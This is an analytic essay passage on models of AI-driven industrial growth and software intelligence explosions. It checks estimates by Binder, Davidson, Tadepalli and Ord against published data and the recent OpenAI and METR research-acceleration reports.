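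The last two factors look too high. Under the production equation for a fixed technology, doubling the workforce without doubling the machines raises output by 59 percent, not 100. And only about a third of the gap between good and average factories comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as better management, according to research Binder cites in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The rest comes from pricing, location and measurement errors. Binder's figures imply a gain of about a sixth for a typical factory, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's tripling.

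This gain happens only once, whatever its size, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. A tenfold rise over ten years would mean growth of 26 percent a year, but growth would then fall back unless machines had also taken over the manual work.

### The first doubling of the robots

Davidson and Hadshar measure the next stage by how long the number of robots takes to double, counting every kind of machine that does physical work. They expect this stage to start later and go more slowly than AI improving itself. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. Robot technology also improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency every one to four years by their guess, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

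By one estimate, the first doubling would take about a year, given today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour. The estimate assumes humanoid robots that reproduce without human help and have to build their factories from scratch. A real build-out would probably be faster at first, since people would help and companies could convert existing factories. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years when demand was high, even though those industries had to hire people.

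The estimate is accurate to within a factor of two or three at best. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix that derives it concludes with "a few years". A calculation of this kind compares the value of machines with the value of what they make in a year, and the appendix's summary table inverts both ratios. The table also gives manufacturing totals of $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, which must be trillions. According to Binder, American businesses own about $27 trillion of buildings and equipment, and manufacturing must account for more than a five-thousandth of that. The mistake in units doesn't affect the ratio between the two totals.

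### A year's doubling from American input-output tables

Binder's estimate is easier to check because it uses published data for 398 American industries in 2017. He added two industries missing from the data, one making robots and one running data centres, and replaced all human labour with their products. He then calculated this economy's Von Neumann growth rate, which assumes that all output is reinvested.

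Each robot in the model costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it can work nearly around the clock. The software that controls the robots runs in data centres, where a server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations per second, in which case one server replaces about 130 workers.

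With those assumptions, the economy grows at a continuously compounded rate of 78.8% a year and doubles in under 11 months. This assumes that factories run day and night except for maintenance, as they might in a wartime mobilisation. The doubling time would be 15 months with today's working hours, and under seven months if machines never stopped. Binder lowered his growth rates somewhat in May 2026, after making the costs of robots and computing more realistic.

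The fastest-growing economy would produce a very different mix of goods from today's. Construction would rise from 5 percent of output to 20 percent, and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent. Robot production would take up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent, because buildings and machinery account for most of the cost of a new automated factory.

This is why expensive robots slow growth less than one might expect. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18. Binder writes in his August 2026 article that a tenfold increase wouldn't affect growth significantly, but this understates the effect, since doubling takes about 70 percent longer.

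The United States doesn't seem to be a special case. Using coarser data for other rich countries and treating labour as free, Binder gets growth rates of 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France, compared with 0.54 for the United States. Ireland's rate is 1.14, but only because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere.

### Ore, oil, delays and consumption

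Binder's 11-month figure is based on the assumptions that raw materials stay as easy to extract as they are now, that new factories start work immediately and that nobody consumes any of the gains. The table gives his results as he relaxes these assumptions, with factories running day and night in every case.

| What changes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.79 | 11 months |
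| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Mining and drilling need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Mining and drilling need ten times as much equipment | 0.32 | 26 months |
| New buildings wait six months to be useful, equipment five weeks | 0.66 | 13 months |
| New buildings wait two years, equipment six months | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 0.50 | 17 months |
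| Solar power with four hours of batteries replaces fossil fuels | 0.45 | 18 months |

Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent, and each halving means processing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. But mining is a small part of the economy, and manufacturers can replace copper with aluminium in most electrical uses if they accept slightly bulkier wires and motors.

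Oil is much scarcer. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and about 1,500 billion that are worth recovering remain. Building a second copy of everything the world has built would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times today's size would need more oil than remains, so a fast-growing economy would have to switch to something else within its first few doublings. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

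Solar and nuclear power slow growth because they need more equipment for each unit of electricity. The solar estimate is also optimistic, because it uses costs projected for 2030 and includes only four hours of battery storage, which is too little to run a factory overnight. Binder estimates that at today's costs, an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

Short construction delays add little to the doubling time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. The average part of a factory sits idle for only about half the construction time, because builders keep installing materials until just before the factory opens. Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months, so the average part would sit idle for only two or three months.

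When he combines several of these effects, by doubling the equipment needed for mining and drilling and adding moderate delays, the doubling time is 14 months. The doubled equipment is meant to account for both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels. But on its own it lowers growth only to 0.70, while his explicit models of solar and nuclear power give 0.45 and 0.50. The 14-month estimate is therefore too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels.

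If people consumed half of the economy's output and the rest was reinvested, output and consumption would both double every 20 months, according to Binder. This is about twice the doubling time with everything reinvested, as expected if "output" means what remains after replacing worn-out machines. Halving the solar economy's growth rate in the same way gives about 0.22 a year, or a doubling time of about three years, before any construction delays. The estimate of "about a year" therefore applies to a fossil-fuelled economy that reinvests everything, and a solar economy that also raised living standards would take perhaps three times as long.

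### Why the first doubling would take longest

Today's rich economies have far too many shops and offices and far too few machine-tool makers to grow at the Von Neumann rate. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take them to shift to the right mix of industries.

Binder starts with a simple case in which investors build a separate robot economy that reinvests all its own output. If they put 13 percent of national output into it each year, about as much as Americans now invest in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only about seven years because the robot economy doubles about once a year, and seven doublings multiply it by 128.

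Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries and finds the fastest path from today's mix of industries to the ideal one without reducing anyone's consumption. Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes far less of them than rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double, since they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment to expand. Everything else needs energy, so Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

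With a half-year delay on new capital and half of output saved, electricity takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. With no delays and almost everything reinvested, the first doubling takes 2.4 years. With a one-year delay and 30 percent saved, it takes just under seven years. Saving more than about 70 percent doesn't help, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Stripping existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most, because most of what people have built is in use, and much of it is housing.

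These times are for an economy where a planner makes no mistakes, robots can do every job from the first day, and production methods stay as they are now, including the use of fossil fuels. Real investors would lose time learning how to build automated factories. But companies will probably have built a good deal of automated industry before AI can do everything, which would shorten the build-up after that point.

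In Binder's model, electricity output takes four years to double from the day AI can do all the work. People are likely to quote the 11-month doubling time from the same series, but applying it from that day would imply that output grows more than 20-fold in those four years.

### Why later doublings could be shorter

Binder's first two estimates hold technology fixed. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as companies make more of them, as other products have. In the past data they look at, production had to double about three times to halve costs in the economy as a whole, one to ten times for chemicals and only 0.2 times for computer chips, a famous exception. The investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of one for robots but doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five doublings of the robot stock for each halving of cost, and therefore for each doubling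 of the growth rate.

This is the power-law equation dA/dt = kA^r again, with A as the number of robots. If the growth rate doubles every time the number of robots doubles n times, r equals 1 + 1/n. Each case in the table starts at a growth rate that would double the number of robots in a year.

| Doublings of the robots for each doubling of the growth rate | r | Time to a thousandfold rise | Doubling time by then |
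|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate never rises | 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.4 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3.9 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 years | 9 hours |

After a thousandfold rise, the range from one to five spans doubling times from hours to months. The historical figures may also mislead. In most industries, production rose as costs fell over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from making more and how much from research that would have happened anyway. If time matters as well as quantity, the cost of robots that double every few months will fall less with each doubling than the cost of past products did.

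Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that an automated industry could grow faster without new technology. Factories could do without offices, payroll systems and drivers' cabs, and could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because the economy will be about a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out.

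Old production methods also become attractive again. Since 1947, American manufacturers have improved mostly by replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but takes more capital. As a result, the economy's Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved. With cheap robot labour, a 1947 steel mill that needs fifty workers may be a better choice than a 2017 mill that needs five workers and far more machinery. Binder lets his model choose methods from several years between 1947 and 2017 wherever the products are similar enough to compare. His central estimate from all these changes is growth of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about removing the offices, which on its own gives growth of 0.88 a year.

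Delays become a much bigger obstacle at these speeds. If each unit of capital produces a units a year and new capital takes w years to start working, steady growth satisfies

g = ae^(−gw)

With a = 1 and a half-year delay, g is 0.70. Making the machines ten times as productive raises g to only 2.65, less than a fourfold increase. Once the doubling time is as short as the delay, further productivity gains raise g less and less, and only shortening the delay makes much difference.

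### How short a doubling time could get

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for an upper limit on how fast an automated industry could double. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can do so in weeks. From these examples, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots and other machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

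They check this against the falling cost of robots. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots as energy-efficient as people, or more than 10,000 per person. That is a billion times as many as companies had made by 2025. Extending the cost trend over a billionfold rise in the number made shortens the doubling time from a year to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fall. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, so the check is better evidence that long extrapolations are unreliable than of how fast robots could multiply.

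The comparison with animals is better but also incomplete. A fruit fly copies itself out of food that other organisms have made, and it doesn't have to build a power station. Similarly, Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or send energy over long distances.

Smaller machines might close some of this gap. An engineer who commented on Part 3 estimated that most industrial processes would run five times as fast if everything were five times smaller, and got a doubling time of about five weeks for a miniature economy. The miniature factories would multiply first and build full-sized goods later. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up like this, so the estimate depends on how much they would slow industry down. Davidson and Hadshar take the same idea much further with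 nanotechnology, machines that build at the scale of atoms.

Binder estimates the limit from energy, because with present technology power generation holds back the growth of an electrified economy more than any other industry does. A large solar farm takes about a year to produce as much energy as went into making it. Most of its material helps it survive 25 years outdoors, which is wasteful if the number of panels doubles every few months.

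He therefore sketches a solar panel designed to last one year. It is a thin plastic film, like the sheets farmers lay over soil, which robots would roll out and staple to the ground. The system, including iron-based batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, generates as much energy as it took to make in about 10 days. Adding the energy needed to build the factories that make it, and the time they take to start up, raises the shortest possible doubling time to 16 days. For his other designs, it ranges from 9 to 23 days.

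This limit applies only to energy, and the design relies on parts that nobody makes at scale. One of them, a catalyst for the batteries, has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Even so, the conclusion that energy could double in weeks would probably still hold if several of these parts performed much worse than hoped.

Energy also limits how many times the economy can double. By Binder's figures, the world uses about 18 terawatts of power now, and covering all its land with these panels would supply about 6,000, which is 333 times as much, or a little over eight doublings. The economy would run out of land in a little over eight years if it doubled every year, and in less than five months if it doubled every 16 days. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the panels use, would run short after two or three doublings, though other designs could avoid caesium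 and seawater contains plenty of iodine.

The economy could still get more out of each unit of energy after that, but very short doubling times can't last long on Earth if energy use has to double along with the economy.

### The dispute over computer chips

Binder accepts that robots and chips might be harder to scale up than energy. Both need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing, which he finds hard to analyse from physics alone. Some people who follow AI closely expect the most advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Robots would need these chips for computing, and AI companies would need them to make better AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots build and run chip factories, the chips train better AI, and the AI designs better robots.

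Commenting as djbinder, Binder replied that he didn't see how chips could be the bottleneck in an economy already arranged for fast growth, because chips are a small part of the capital it needs and it can compensate for slow factories by building more of them early. But he admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a larger industry in his tables might conceal a chip problem. He also said that if computing cost 1,000 times more than he assumed, it could slow growth substantially, though he expected costs to keep falling.

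That last possibility deserves more weight than he gives it. The estimate of brain power behind his model has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, but his pessimistic case covers only a tenfold increase in cost. Chip factories also have to run for an unusually long time before the energy passing through them matches the energy that went into building them. In Part 4, this takes 151 days for a factory making simple power chips, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelter. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow more than a thousandfold in 151 days.

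Binder's answer is fairly convincing for an economy that doubles once a year, as long as AI doesn't need far more computing than he assumes. It is less convincing for the first few years, when the world would have to expand the chip industry from its starting size, and much less convincing for an economy that doubles in weeks.

### Robots in 2026

The number of robots has grown much more slowly than any of these estimates. *The Industrial Explosion* reports that the world's robots last doubled in six years, or about 12 percent growth a year. Most of these robots are industrial arms and similar machines. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025.

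Robot prices are closer to what the models assume. According to Binder, Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. Full-sized humanoids made in small numbers still cost a few hundred thousand dollars, he notes in Part 1, but he thinks mass production could bring them below $100,000 because their parts resemble those of a car. Goldman Sachs estimated that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 percent in a year, compared with the 15 to 20 percent it had forecast.

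Robots' abilities lag further behind. AI can now control robots well enough to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. A $13,500 robot that does those jobs still falls short of the one in Binder's model, which does the work of four people anywhere in a mine, a steelworks or a machine shop. Binder argues that robots lack the intelligence for this work rather than the body, because remote-controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the 1940s and now perform surgery. If he is right, robots could become much more useful quite suddenly, with little change in their hardware.

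Binder's model has tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation and hundreds of millions by the eighth year. To check whether manufacturers could realistically make that many, Part 2 compares the model with a supply-chain study by the research group Epoch AI, which found that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. In the same study, established kinds of robot had doubled in 10 to 16 months, so doubling in about a year has precedent for a single product.

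The Japanese manufacturer FANUC has run a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001 in which its robots assemble more FANUC robots around the clock, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). This hasn't set off an industrial explosion, presumably because the robots' steel, motors and chips still come from an economy that needs human workers.

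## How fast AI could improve itself

AI might improve itself much faster than automated factories could multiply, because a company that finds a better algorithm can install it on computers it already has. If the algorithm halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many of them, perhaps within days. Robots that assemble robots still have to wait for steel, motors and chips, and estimates for automated industry put their doubling time at about a year.

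In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe how AI could rapidly improve itself without new chips. Once AI can do all of AI research without people, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up at once. It might not keep speeding up, though, because a larger workforce also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

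### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the speed at which an AI's intelligence rises as the "optimization power" applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance". Optimization power is design effort weighted by the skill behind it, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

If the effort put into improving an AI doubles, the AI improves twice as fast, unless the difficulty of improving it also doubles, in which case its speed of improvement doesn't change. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply after the crossover, the point at which the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially when difficulty is constant, and faster than exponentially when difficulty falls.

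The ratio is close to being a definition, so it can't forecast anything until someone measures how quickly difficulty rises.

### When research pays for more research

Economists usually describe rising difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord explains how recent work applies it to AI:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers and δ sets the time scale. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, and a larger β makes it fall faster.

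Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers C. More efficient software lets the same computers run more researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek use the same step in a 2026 working paper, where A measures the computational efficiency of AI that does research as well as people do.

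The return to software research, λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run when research input doubles once. If the return is above 1, doubling the input more than doubles efficiency, so the same computers can run more than twice as many AI researchers. This provides more extra research than the next round of improvement needs. If the return is below 1, each round provides less than the next one needs.

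Eth and Davidson call this ratio r. The exponent r in the power-law equation dA/dt = kA^r is a different quantity, equal here to 1 + λ − β. The ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates.

The return is easier to estimate than λ or β separately. If the number of researchers grows steadily, the return equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI software efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the corresponding continuous rates, 0.92 and 0.86, gives a return of 1.07.

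Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Work on computer chess gives 0.83, two studies of computer vision give 1.2 and 1.26, and one of language models gives 1.89. Most of these estimates have wide ranges that include 1.

The table shows what these returns would imply if the first doubling of efficiency after full automation took three months, compared with about nine months at Tadepalli's current rate. It assumes that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

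| Return | Where the figure comes from | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 11 months | 5.1 years |
| 1 | The threshold | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's estimate | 2 months | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | Computer vision | 1 month | 1.6 years |
| 1.89 | Language models | 5 days | 10 months |
| 4 | Top of Eth and Davidson's range | 20 hours | 7 months |

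A return slightly above 1 makes little difference over a thousandfold rise. Progress accelerates at a return of 1.07, but the rise finishes only five months sooner than at a return of 1, where progress doesn't accelerate. The starting speed matters more in this range. If the first doubling took a year, every total would be four times as long, and the rise would take almost two and a half years even at a return of 4.

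In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from both chips and software, so three years' worth would be a large advance but might fall well short of superintelligence.

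Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since A measures efficiency and not intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves cleverer.

### Many researchers or better ones

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli doesn't believe this, and it seems unlikely.

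His own model divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power does on the tasks AI can perform. Capability is the share of tasks AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't perform. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. A lasting acceleration therefore needs a return above 1 on both.

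Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, then finds the length at which an AI succeeds in half its attempts. This "time horizon" has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from bigger computers, he gets a return of 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

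Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. In 49 percent of the draws, both returns were above 1, and in another 37 percent, only efficiency fell short. He warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Most of the uncertainty he could trace to a single input came from the speed of efficiency gains. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

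The capability result depends on a rather bold extrapolation. METR's tasks have clear answers and take people at most 16 hours, according to Ord, whereas a research project can take months. Ord adds that a time horizon could become infinite just because an AI had become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. That AI might still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

### Whether experiments need more chips

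AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power needed to run the automated researchers, not the power needed for their experiments. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips might spend much of their time waiting for results.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Whether that is enough depends on how large the experiments need to be. Suppose research effort depends equally on the number of researchers and the number of experiments, so that doubling both doubles it. If doubling efficiency doubles both, the return still has to exceed only 1. But if useful experiments have to be as big as the largest training runs, and those still need as much compute as before, only the number of researchers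 doubles. Effort then rises by 41 percent, so the return has to exceed 2.

Past data can't easily distinguish these cases, because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. The usual estimates attribute all the progress to the researchers. If additional experiments contributed to that progress, the return to researchers alone is lower than the table suggests. Estimates of how easily researchers can substitute for computing power range from not at all to quite easily, as Tadepalli notes.

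*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models are badly specified. It recommends targeted experiments, such as rationing the chips of one research team at a company and measuring how much the team slows down.

The other obstacle that Eth and Davidson examine is training time. Training a new generation of AI could take months, no matter how many researchers are available. They suggest that more efficient algorithms could shorten each training run, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a more capable model.

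### Why generation time matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute, which takes one generation time. Ord proves that, when AI improves in steps like this, its capability becomes infinite at a definite date only under two conditions:

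1. The generation times, added together for ever, come to a finite total.
2. The gains, added together for ever, have no upper limit.

Both hold in Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion, where AIs doing research speed up the computers they run on and so work faster each time. The generations take 2 years, then 1, then 0.5 and so on. The first four take 3.75 years in total and the first ten take 3.996, and the total never exceeds four years.

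Generation times can shrink towards zero and still shrink too slowly for a singularity. Suppose they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, and so do the next four, and the next eight. The total therefore grows without limit, and there is no singularity however much the AI improves in each generation. The AI researcher Hans Moravec found a version of this threshold before Ord. If the tenth generation of machines worked only ten times as fast as the first, that would be too slow, but a hundred times as fast would be enough if the pattern continued.

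A minimum generation time keeps computer speed from becoming infinite but may barely change the takeoff. Suppose no generation in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five generations then last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one lasts a month. Computers become a thousand times as fast after 51.5 months, instead of 48 without the minimum.

Growth can also be explosive when the generation time never shrinks. Suppose each generation takes six months and turns a capability of A into A + A².

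| Time | A | Average doubling time over the last six months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | |
| 6 months | 2 | 6 months |
| 1 year | 6 | 3.8 months |
| 18 months | 42 | 2.1 months |
| 2 years | 1,806 | 1.1 months |
| 2.5 years | 3,263,442 | 17 days |

If the same gains compounded continuously, A would become infinite after six months. When they come in steps, A has only doubled by then, and it stays finite at every later date. But a takeoff can be hard without A becoming infinite. If human level corresponds to 42 in this example, the next system is 43 times as capable and arrives six months later. If a generation takes one month, the whole rise from 1 to 1,806 takes four months.

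The doubling time in the table approaches zero while the generation time stays at six months, so shrinking doubling times don't show that a singularity is coming. People living through this takeoff would also get less warning than the averages suggest, because A would stay at 42 for six months and then jump.

A mathematical singularity can also be very gradual. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times shrink only slightly faster than 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each generation adds less than the one before. Both conditions hold, so A eventually becomes infinite, but this would take about a century if the first generation took a year.

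Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but a better training method takes months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest improvements change only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out soon if nothing else improves. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as machines took over from people, settle into much faster exponential growth once generations couldn't get any shorter, and then level off.

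He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. These reports seem more useful than another benchmark score, since they would show how long people had to react between one system and the next.

### Objections to an overnight takeoff

Most of the objections predate the equations. In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the subject on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He argued that people had improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years but had never redesigned their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would be able to improve its own ability to make improvements. He thought the result would probably either fizzle out or go extremely fast, because progress at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns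 of just the right strength.

Hanson answered that most progress comes from many small improvements, made in different places and then shared or sold. A project that tried to develop everything itself would therefore fall behind the rest of the economy. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory built computer tools in the 1960s partly to make its own engineers better at building tools. The group produced the mouse but didn't take over the computer industry. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was weak because the tools never changed the engineers' brains.

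AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected. Several large companies stay close to one another, and their systems learned from vast amounts of human writing. The estimated returns also fit badly with Yudkowsky's expectation that a moderate pace would require a coincidence. They cluster around 1, where, in the example above, a thousandfold rise takes between one and a half and five years. This doesn't settle the debate, since people still do part of the research and the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

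In the same year, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall complained that many stories of an overnight takeoff were circular. They begin with an AI of roughly human ability, then have it redesign its software, hardware and supply chain by itself within hours. An AI that could do this would already be far beyond any human, so the stories start with the ability they are supposed to explain. Hall thought a young AI would do better to specialise in whatever it did best and buy everything else, because the rest of the world would keep improving those things faster than it could.

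Hall's point is strong against a lone program on one computer but weaker against a company with enough chips to run a million AI researchers. None of them needs to be better than a good human researcher, because there are so many and they can work day and night. But Eth and Davidson start from this situation and expect dramatic advances within months, not overnight, so Hall may still be right about the scenarios he had in mind.

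In 2014 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that self-improving superintelligences already existed, in the form of companies. Intel used tens of thousands of engineers and many computers to design better chips, which it then used to design the next ones. This produced decades of steady improvement but no explosion. Unlike in Solomonoff's example, however, better chips didn't make Intel's engineers think faster. Naam's example still shows that improving one input can leave the overall pace unchanged.

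Naam also thought that building a mind twice as intelligent would probably be more than twice as hard. Suppose each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much work as the last, and a mind twice as intelligent works twice as fast. Each doubling would then take twice as long as the one before, and progress would slow down. This would be a return below 1, which is possible, but nobody had measured the return by 2014.

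### Naam's new case and the replies

Naam has since estimated, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that the current loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, today's loop is at 0.1 to 0.2, far below the published returns of 0.8 to 4. Part of the gap is probably because those returns describe AI that can do all the research, while Naam uses data on what AI contributes now. He still expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

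Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up Naam's reasons. AI could automate only short pieces of the research, each gain in capability produced a smaller speedup, and keeping up the pace took exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. Six weeks later, evidence from Anthropic called that claim into question.

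Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but progress still accelerates if β is smaller than λ.

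The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes this progress to persistence, a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields and thousands of rounds of practice on problems with checkable answers. He thinks the same factors apply to AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, though he has long argued that today's models are less useful than they seem because they lack some basic learning abilities.

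The comparison with mathematics is good evidence that AI can go from poor to excellent within a few years. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI would improve after that. A computer can check a proof quickly and with little computation, but checking a new way of training large models may take a large training run.

### How much AI already helps

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on what its AI systems do in research. In September the company said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked.

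A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), estimates how often the agents complete, without help, the tasks researchers give them. In October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success varied a lot by type of work. They completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

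Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, but the figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers may assign harder work as the agents improve, in which case the true gain is larger. They may also avoid assigning work they know agents can't do, which would make the agents look more capable than they are.

More activity doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. In its September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of code and experiments. People there still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, a fair question while people make those decisions.

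To measure the progress itself, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast in the past year as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, based on a score that combines many tests. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

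METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

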